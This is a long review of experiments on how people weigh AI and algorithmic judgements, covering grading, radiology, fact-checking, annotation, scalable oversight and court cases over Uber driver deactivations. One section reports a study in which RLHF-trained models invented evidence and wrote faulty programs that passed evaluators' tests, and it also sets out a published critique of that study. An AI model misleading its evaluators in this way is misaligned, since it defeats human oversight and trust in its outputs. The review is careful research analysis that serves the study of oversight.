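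The answer list also made the task easier than ordinary marking. This helps to isolate the label's effect, because a teacher who left a harsh mark in place had the evidence against it on the same page. But the researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not show what teachers would do with an ambiguous essay, a tight deadline or a grading system that explained its marks.

### What the teachers thought of the algorithm

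After marking, the teachers rated the source of the 5 on its ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and on how well they understood its reasons. They rated it much less favourably when they thought it was an algorithm, by up to 2 points on a scale from −5 to +5. When asked later how willing they were to let AI grade students, they averaged −1.03 on the same scale. Despite this low opinion, the teachers had left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from an algorithm.

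As an explanation, Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness can make a grader look competent. They calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh marks. This calculation, a mediation analysis, multiplies the label's effect on the ability rating by the relationship between that rating and the gap.

For harsh marks, the product of the two links was positive, at 0.22 points. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's, so the label's effect on the rating was negative. The product can then be positive only if the other link is also negative, meaning that teachers who rated the grader's ability lower corrected its harsh mark less. The paper's explanation is the reverse of this, and it describes the AI label as raising perceived competence in one passage and lowering it in another.

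Another problem is that the teachers rated the grader after marking the exercise, so a teacher who had just overruled it may have rated it lower for that reason. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. These doubts do not apply to the label's effect on harsh marks, because that finding rests on random assignment, but the reason for the effect remains unclear.

The label's effect on harsh marks was between 0.44 and 0.53 points among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who rated themselves as good with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a first degree, those in the sciences and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the true differences between groups may be smaller. The results still don't support choosing reviewers for their confidence with technology.

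### When a correction takes extra work

Disagreeing with a score may take a manager more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant checked ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. A typical screen showed the statement "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the "AI" figures by hand so that they could control the errors.

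The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants who rejected a figure also had to type in the right one. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven figures, four of which were wrong.

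Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer figures than those who only had to click. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the other group. The difference in accuracy was not significant after controlling for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have moved the criterion towards acceptance without clearly changing how well people could tell right figures from wrong ones.

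This matters for a firm that requires a written reason for every case the supervisor marks as a failure. The requirement might keep her from rejecting some good cases but also lead her to pass more bad ones. Because most of the agent's cases are good, her accuracy could rise even as the kettle customer became less likely to get a refund. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge a figure and another correct it.

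In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the quality of the first three figures had no meaningful effect on later answers. Early performance did matter in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, but those participants saw the model's score. Beck and colleagues don't describe any such feedback, so participants who overlooked the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. The researchers offer two other explanations: people already held firm beliefs about AI, or they judged each figure separately.

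The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or the participants may already have been doing their best. More effort also does little for a reviewer who does not understand the rules for what to count. Participants caught only 31 per cent of the errors that broke one of these rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. They caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category.

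No group read the tables without suggestions. The AI's suggestions may therefore not explain every error that participants accepted, because a person who misunderstood the rule could have picked the same wrong figure unaided.

### Sceptics and a system that is usually wrong

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Sceptics rejected more correct figures than those with more favourable attitudes, but they accepted fewer wrong ones and were more accurate overall. The pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance they found.

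However, the mix of cases favoured the sceptics. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57 per cent and one who accepted everything 43 per cent. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same readiness to reject its figures could have made the sceptics less accurate than the others. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may also have differed from the others in ways the survey did not cover.

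### Seeing a recommendation or seeing none

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments that included a group that saw no AI verdict. The task came from systematic reviewing, in which researchers read the abstracts of many papers and decide which papers to include in a summary of the evidence. The 977 participants were graduate students and professionals from Western countries, and people from Asia with bachelor's degrees.

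The researchers randomly assigned participants to see AI recommendations to include the papers, AI disapprovals, or no AI input. Each participant saw some abstracts with the name of a prestigious journal, some with the name of a less prestigious one, and some with no journal name. The AI's verdict shifted decisions consistently in all three populations. The journal's name had a limited effect, mainly leading people to include irrelevant papers from prestigious journals.

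The abstract-screening experiments randomly assigned participants to see approval or disapproval from an AI, so the shift in their decisions cannot come from people who would have made those decisions anyway. The teacher experiment lacked this comparison. But the abstract-screening experiments had no group that received the same verdicts from a human colleague, so they cannot show that people defer to AI in particular. The weak effect of the journals' names does not settle this, because a journal's name only hints at the answer to the participant's question, while an AI's verdict answers it directly.

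### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that 227 professional radiologists did not improve when shown estimates from an AI more accurate than they were. They would have improved if they had simply deferred to it. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

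The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, as measured by AUROC. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18.3 per cent, but on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to that opinion.

The average includes both gains and losses. The radiologists did better when the AI rated an abnormality very unlikely and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure, but tended to do worse when they had been confident that there was no abnormality.

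To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how a person combines two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(own odds)

The person's own odds come from the X-ray and any clinical history. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's estimate favours the abnormality being present. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has weights b and d both equal to 1. A person shows automation bias if b is larger than d, and what the researchers call automation neglect if b is smaller. Automation bias has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere because it refers only to these weights.

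A second error, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect, is to count some of the evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI detected. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore the one for the information the AI adds, but a person making this error uses the ratio for the AI's estimate taken alone.

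For example, suppose a radiologist is 75 per cent sure that an abnormality is present, which is odds of 3 to 1. The AI's estimate alone would multiply the odds by 4, but given her own reading, it justifies multiplying them by only 1.5. The correct result is therefore 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. If she treats the two readings as independent, she reaches 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. If she also gives the AI half its proper weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 4 and reaches 6 to 1, or 86 per cent, which is still too far towards the AI's estimate even though she has underweighted it.

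In other cases, a radiologist would adjust her judgment in the wrong direction. An AI's estimate of a 40 per cent chance of an abnormality may be high for a typical patient but low for one whose X-ray shows an obvious shadow. If she has already seen the shadow, the estimate should make her less sure that the abnormality is present. She becomes more sure instead if she forgets that the AI was looking at the same shadow.

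Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain the losses. A person who makes only that mistake adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes because of the AI improves. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both mistakes. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate.

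The supervisor at the customer-service firm could count evidence twice in the same way, by treating an AI judge's score as separate evidence from her own reading of the same transcript. She could then become more confident about the refund than the evidence justifies, even if she considers herself sceptical of AI judges.

The radiologists had good reason to take the task seriously, since they did this work professionally and some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients, and the bonus did not significantly change the effect of the AI. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists saw the same patients again after at least two weeks. Their answers moved noticeably towards an AI estimate shown in the current session, but not towards one shown in an earlier session. However, no patient's treatment depended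 on their answers, and radiologists who used one system for a long time might learn when to trust it.

### Tutors who overrode correct advice

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online who had no professional tutoring experience. After a short training module, both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it praised effort or a specific achievement instead of just writing "good job". GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80 per cent of the time.

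Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four AI displays. The simplest display showed only the AI's verdict, and the others added written reasons, highlighted text or both. The table compares judgments made with the simplest display to those made without AI.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
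| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

The tutors rejected correct advice more often than the non-tutors did. When the AI was right, they still answered wrongly in a fifth of cases after seeing its verdict. A wrong verdict also raised their error rate by 14 percentage points. The first column shows that, even without the AI, the tutors made the same mistake as it did in about half of the cases where it was wrong, so counting every wrong answer they shared with it would greatly exaggerate its influence.

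The overall effect of the AI's verdict depends on how often it is right. For the tutors, the verdict removed 4.5 errors per 100 cases where the AI was right and added 14.4 per 100 where it was wrong. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the net gain is only 0.7 percentage points. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, its verdicts would add to the tutors' errors overall if its accuracy were below about 76 per cent, and to the non-tutors' errors if it were below about 71 per cent.

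The difference in how often the AI was right helps to reconcile the tutoring result with Beck and colleagues' finding about sceptics. People who distrusted the AI did better in the emissions experiment, where most of the figures that counted were wrong, while people who followed its advice more did better in the tutoring experiment, where most of the advice was right. A firm therefore needs to know how often its system is right before it can tell whether its reviewers are too trusting or too suspicious, but it often wants the reviewers to find that out.

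The evidence about expertise is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate at this task than the non-tutors. They were also much younger, averaging 22 years old versus 39. Chen and colleagues found that the tutors did worse overall, but the difference between the two groups' gains from AI was not statistically significant.

Written reasons made participants more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, with no significant change in accuracy. The reasons also slowed the work. The tutors took about 6 seconds per case with the verdict alone and 10 with the reasons.

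### Managers who declined low ratings

In the experiments so far, participants had no personal interest in the answer, but a manager who rates an employee may have to keep working with that person. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each manager evaluated a hypothetical employee and could either use an algorithm's rating of how well the employee dealt with customers or rely on their own judgement.

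About 60 per cent of managers used the algorithm's recommendation when it was a high rating, compared with about 42 per cent when it was a low one. The researchers linked the lower figure to managers' concern about damaging their relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was faulty. This fits the pattern in appraisals without algorithms, where most employees receive one of the top two ratings.

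Some managers could adjust the final rating, but they were no more willing to use a low one than managers with no control over it. Others could change how much weight the calculation gave to each kind of customer feedback, and their use of the low-rating algorithm rose to 63 per cent. According to UNSW Business School, these managers felt they understood how the algorithm reached its result. But changing the weights can also change the rating, so some may have accepted a different rating from the one they would have rejected.

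The experiment recorded whether managers used the algorithm, which is different from whether they judged the employee correctly. A manager who rejects a low rating is under-relying on the algorithm if the rating is deserved, but protects the employee if it is unfair, even if the manager's motive was to avoid an awkward conversation.

### Why harsh scores stood in one study and met resistance in another

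The teachers corrected less of a harsh error when it came from an algorithm, while the managers were reluctant to use an algorithm's low rating. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. The teacher experiment (Goulas et al.) compared an algorithm with a colleague, while the manager experiment compared an algorithm's low ratings with its high ones. The teachers' results can be arranged in the same way by expressing the average gap as a share of the original 3-point error.

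| | Harsh mark or low rating | Lenient mark or high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, colleague label: share of the error remaining | 46% | 64% |
| Teachers, algorithm label: share of the error remaining | 53% | 60% |
| Managers: share who used the algorithm | 42% | 60% |

Teachers relied less on a mark that hurt the student than on one that helped, whichever label they saw. Managers were similarly less willing to use a rating that hurt the employee. Only the direction of the two results can be compared, because one measures the size of an error and the other a share of people. The teachers' result may also come partly from a reluctance to give any student 2 out of 10.

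The direction of the error therefore explains much of the apparent conflict, and the rest is the effect of the label. Teachers treated harsh and lenient errors differently by 18 percentage points when the mark was a colleague's and by 8 when it was an algorithm's. Their opinion of the colleague also depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, while their opinion of the algorithm hardly changed. Goulas and colleagues infer that teachers see an algorithm as following fixed rules. A teacher with that view might blame a colleague's harsh mark on a bad mood but look for a reason behind an algorithm's. The managers might have behaved the same way, but no group of them received a low rating from a human.

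The managers' relationship with the person being judged plausibly explains their resistance. The teachers were marking an exercise by a student they would never meet, whereas the managers had to imagine working with the employee afterwards. Neither experiment varied how close the relationship was, so this explanation is based on the concerns the managers reported. If it is correct, managers should accept low ratings more readily for people outside their own teams. A supervisor reviewing a software agent would also have less reason to resist a low score than a manager reviewing a colleague, unless the supervisor runs the agent and its failures count against her.

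Expertise cannot explain the difference, because the teachers and the managers were both experienced at the kind of judgement they were making. Its effect was also inconsistent across the experiments. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and the tutors followed it less than the non-tutors did, but among the teachers the label seemed to matter most to those with more education.

Differences in stakes do not explain it either, since the stakes were low in both experiments. The teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, and the employee in the managers' experiment was fictional. Bonuses for accuracy made little difference to the radiologists or to the people checking emissions figures, but a bonus is a poor substitute for the consequences of a real appraisal. A manager who overrules a low rating at work may avoid a quarrel with the employee but then have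 to explain to a superior why he ignored the software.

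## Experiments on people who evaluate an AI with its answers in view

The teachers, radiologists and managers in those experiments judged a student, an X-ray or an employee. When a firm evaluates an AI system, its reviewers judge the AI's own answers, usually while reading them.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it. The study is part of research on scalable oversight, or how to check AI systems that know more than the people checking them. The researchers recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on their own knowledge.

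The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked it directly beforehand, it answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. They gave their own answer and the probability that this answer was right, then questioned the model, and then gave a final answer and probability. The researchers suggested tactics, such as asking the model for specific facts before an answer.

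Participants typically gave the model's answer a 0.53 probability of being correct before the conversation and 0.81 afterwards. Their own accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but the model's original answers were 75 per cent accurate, so participants would have done better by always copying them.

Participants had some success telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. The model had originally answered one question per participant wrong, 192 in all, and participants got 72 of those right.

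In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40 others, the participant noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from its various replies, or did both. The remaining 12 included slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a more advanced model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another.

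### Arguments for both answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. Asking people to consider the opposite view is an established way to reduce it. Recchia and colleagues therefore had half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer, before questioning it.

Participants who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's original answer. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for those who had not. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, with no matching loss of accuracy on the others. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so another experiment would need to confirm the result.

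Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, but the planned test found no significant benefit. The participants who read both arguments also gave slightly worse probability estimates by the Brier score, which penalises hesitant right answers as well as confident wrong ones. Reading a case for each side made them more doubtful about a model that was right three times out of four. A firm that mainly wants its reviewers to catch errors might accept this extra doubt if it knew that they were catching more errors.

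### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first study could consult only the model, and spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI tools. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

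Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without them.

Participants in both groups gave a probability before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after doing their research. Their confidence in the answer rose when they read it and again when they researched it, even when the answer was wrong.

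A search that finds nothing against an answer can be a good reason to trust it more. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and research exposes 30 per cent of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. An answer that survives the research then has an 81 per cent chance of being right. A reviewer's confidence in the wrong answers that research exposed would fall to zero, so her average confidence in all wrong answers would drop from 75 to 57 per cent. But the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to searches that found no contradiction. Misleading web pages could also have raised their confidence.

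The participants' explanations support the first possibility. One, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". GPT-4's research questions were often little help in finding such information. When the answer was wrong, experts judged only 39 per cent of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

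In the first of the study's two waves, participants who received the research questions did slightly worse than the others. In the second, each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, and this difference disappeared. Even with the bonus, participants became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

Everyone in the main study saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the study cannot show how the research would have affected people who had not seen it. A separate group of ten people did the task without the AI and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent.

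The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for the group of ten. Most scored close to 75 per cent, the score they would have got by copying GPT-4 every time. This pattern is consistent with people deferring to GPT-4, but the researchers did not assign people to the smaller group at random, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

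### How a team can do well without catching errors

An earlier experiment by Bowman and others (2022) was more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those conversations for *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of their work. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

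The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This way, a person and a model together can outscore either one alone without anyone detecting a mistake, but the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since people may also have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in a reading task, where participants had too little time to finish the story and could not have known the answers.

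The 2026 paper claims negative results only for the simple methods it tested, and notes that confirmation bias might be weaker among expert reviewers. It also warns that even when the model's answer is hidden, an evaluator who expects a capable model to be right and can guess its answer may favour that answer.

Both models in these studies date from 2023. A newer model would probably answer more of the questions correctly, so people who deferred to it would make fewer mistakes. The model's remaining mistakes might be harder for a non-expert to find, but these studies did not test that.

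### Which parts of an AI's verdict cause over-reliance

GPT-4's answers in the second study combined a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated these parts to see which misled people. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. The sentences came from its answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

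An assistant built on a later version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had already checked each sentence. It split the sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The raters were therefore like a supervisor who reads an AI judge's report before judging an agent's work.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They defined its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached that verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant agreed with labels from trained fact-checkers 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters working alone.

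The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The assistant was right on 60.5 per cent of these, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3 per cent. People could therefore improve on the assistant's answers, but following the assistant could also make them less accurate than they would be unaided.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated sentences while different parts of the assistant's report were on the screen. One group saw none of the report. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups.

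| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |
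| Two reports with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues counted a display as causing over-reliance if it made raters significantly less accurate on sentences the assistant got wrong. Showing the quotes, reasoning and verdict together had this effect, whether or not the screen also showed the assistant's confidence. So did showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning.

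The confidence figures should have made raters cautious. The display described 65 per cent as "low" confidence, and the figure for every sentence in this comparison was below that. Raters also saw a warning that the information could be misleading. They still followed wrong verdicts often enough to do worse than raters with no help.

The drop in raters' accuracy was not statistically significant when they saw only the verdict or only the reasoning. But at least one of these results narrowly missed the threshold, so the experiment does not show that seeing only the verdict is harmless.

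Raters who saw the quotes without the reasoning or verdict did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. The assistant had chosen the quotes, so they were not independent evidence, but they came word for word from web pages and raters had to draw their own conclusions. A supervisor who saw the payments ledger entry but not the AI judge's verdict on the refund would be in a similar position.

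### Opposite verdicts on the same sentence

One group saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This kept raters from over-relying on the assistant, but they also lost the benefit of its correct verdicts. Their overall accuracy was the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly lower than that of raters without help.

The raters may have ignored the reports, which together were about twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, opposing arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but those participants could then question the model. Neither experiment isolated the reason for the difference.

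### Practised raters and the limits of the quotes

Showing raters a verdict did harm more consistently than showing them quotes helped. In one follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. Those who saw quotes, reasoning and a verdict still over-relied on the assistant. Those who saw only quotes scored 72.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than the 68.9 per cent scored by raters without help.

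In a later round, people from the same pool were more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotes no longer improved their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, and a display that included the assistant's verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. A display that a firm tests on new reviewers could therefore have a different effect once those reviewers have learned the job.

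Jain and colleagues also tested having the assistant judge the sentences it was confident about and people judge the other 280. When the human judgments came from a majority vote of unaided raters, this combination was right on 89.3 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the assistant alone. With raters who saw search results and quotes, it was right on 91.3 per cent.

Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the researchers let earlier participants take part again. They also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which may make the combination look better than it is. The method works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy.

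### How suggestions raise a model's score

Labels that people produce while seeing an AI's suggestions can also be used as the standard for scoring that AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured how much this changes the score. In the experiment, 410 annotators recruited online produced more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston.

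In the main task, annotators read 200 quotes about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic and labelled each with the themes it expressed. The 20 labels included "Family & Friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated and "Unmet community needs". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

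The researchers compared each model's labels with the people's labels using F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also chose. Recall is the share of the people's labels that the model also chose. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, suppose people apply a label to 10 quotes, and the model applies it to 20, including six of those 10. Precision is 0.30, recall is 0.60, and F1 is 0.40. Now suppose people see the model's suggestions and apply the label to 18 quotes, 16 of which the model also chose. The model's F1 rises to 0.84, although its labels have not changed.

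In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 against unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Both increases are measured examples of the inflation calculated earlier for the refund case.

The increase varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support", a label about the role of community organisations, rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81, since the model and the unaided annotators already largely agreed on it.

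The suggestions also made annotators agree with one another more. Unaided annotators unanimously chose GPT-4's suggested labels 8 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that their labels are reliable, but here part of the agreement came from showing everyone the same suggestions.

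A second model might not have been an independent check, because GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels matched those of the unaided annotators.

Annotators who saw suggestions generally said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. They did not work faster, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions listed as text averaged 78 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators. Some of the extra time was probably spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

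### Why the assisted labels may not be worse

The unaided score of 0.47 is not GPT-4's true accuracy, because the task was subjective and even unaided annotators agreed only slightly to moderately about many of the labels. A person choosing from a long list can also overlook a theme that a suggestion would bring to mind. For example, unaided annotators found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, while annotators with GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A researcher would reach different conclusions about the community from the two sets of labels, but the experiment cannot show which set is better.

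The result shows that the assisted labels were no longer an independent test of the models. The annotators were online workers without special knowledge of the communities, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might be more willing to reject suggestions.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task gives a rough idea of what happens when there is a right answer. Suppose a developer measured the assistant's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences by how often individual raters agreed with it. The assistant was actually right 60.5 per cent of the time. The accuracies in the earlier table imply the following rates of agreement, if every rating counts simply as "accurate" or "inaccurate":

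| What raters saw | Assistant's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 58% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 62% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 74% |

Showing the full report would make the assistant look about 13 percentage points more accurate than it was. Without help, the raters' mistakes would make it look slightly less accurate than it was. Showing the quotes would bring the measured accuracy close to the true figure on these sentences, although partly because mistakes in opposite directions would cancel out.

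### Training a model to win approval

Developers also use people's judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training could make the model's mistakes more convincing through the loop described earlier.

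*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models on two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it worked.

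The researchers compared each model before and after training. For the story task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had found that evaluators tended to rely on simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in approval of all answers (percentage points) |
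|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. For a fair comparison, the researchers calculated how often evaluators accepted wrong answers from only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators did not know which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

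The evaluators' comments suggested how the trained models had persuaded them. On the story task, the models invented evidence or selected only the passages that supported the wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that passed all of the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

### Problems with the training experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. During training on the story task, the code cut each story so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward models did not see the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

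When Chandna and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the original design, the model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, almost every time. They then supplied the full stories to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

The missing text was not the only cause of the original result. When the researchers removed the text again but kept the other changes, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They lacked the computing time to separate the effects of the newer model and the added reasoning.

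The programming task had a milder version of the same issue, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short. The original team replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues consider these limits bugs and object that the original paper never mentions them.

The check also has gaps, because Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups, the story task with general chatbot preferences, and did not repeat the tests on people. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and nothing in the check contradicts that. The check casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce models like these, since most of the story training gave the model little chance to learn the right answer and a strong incentive to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues still consider the general risk real, and say that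 training on user reactions has already led production systems to mislead people.

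## Court and inquiry records of workers judged by system reports

The managers who rejected an algorithm's low rating were judging a fictional employee. Court and inquiry records cover real workers who lost pay, jobs or their freedom after a system reported unfavorably on them. These records also show what employers did with the reports, which the experiments leave out.

Disputed cases reach court because something went wrong, so they show how a review can fail but not how often reviews fail. Suppose a taxi platform's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and its staff clear 900 of them. Those 900 have no reason to sue, and most of the other 100 may lack the money or the evidence. If four of those 100 go to court, the judges can find out how the staff handled those four cases, but their judgments won't show how well the staff handled the other 996.

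### Two Uber employees who had to agree

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber's risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa used software to detect possible fraud by drivers. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment in the case, Uber deactivated a driver only after two members of the team agreed.

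The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. Much of the drivers' case therefore depended on whether the two employees had decided anything or had only passed on the software's decision.

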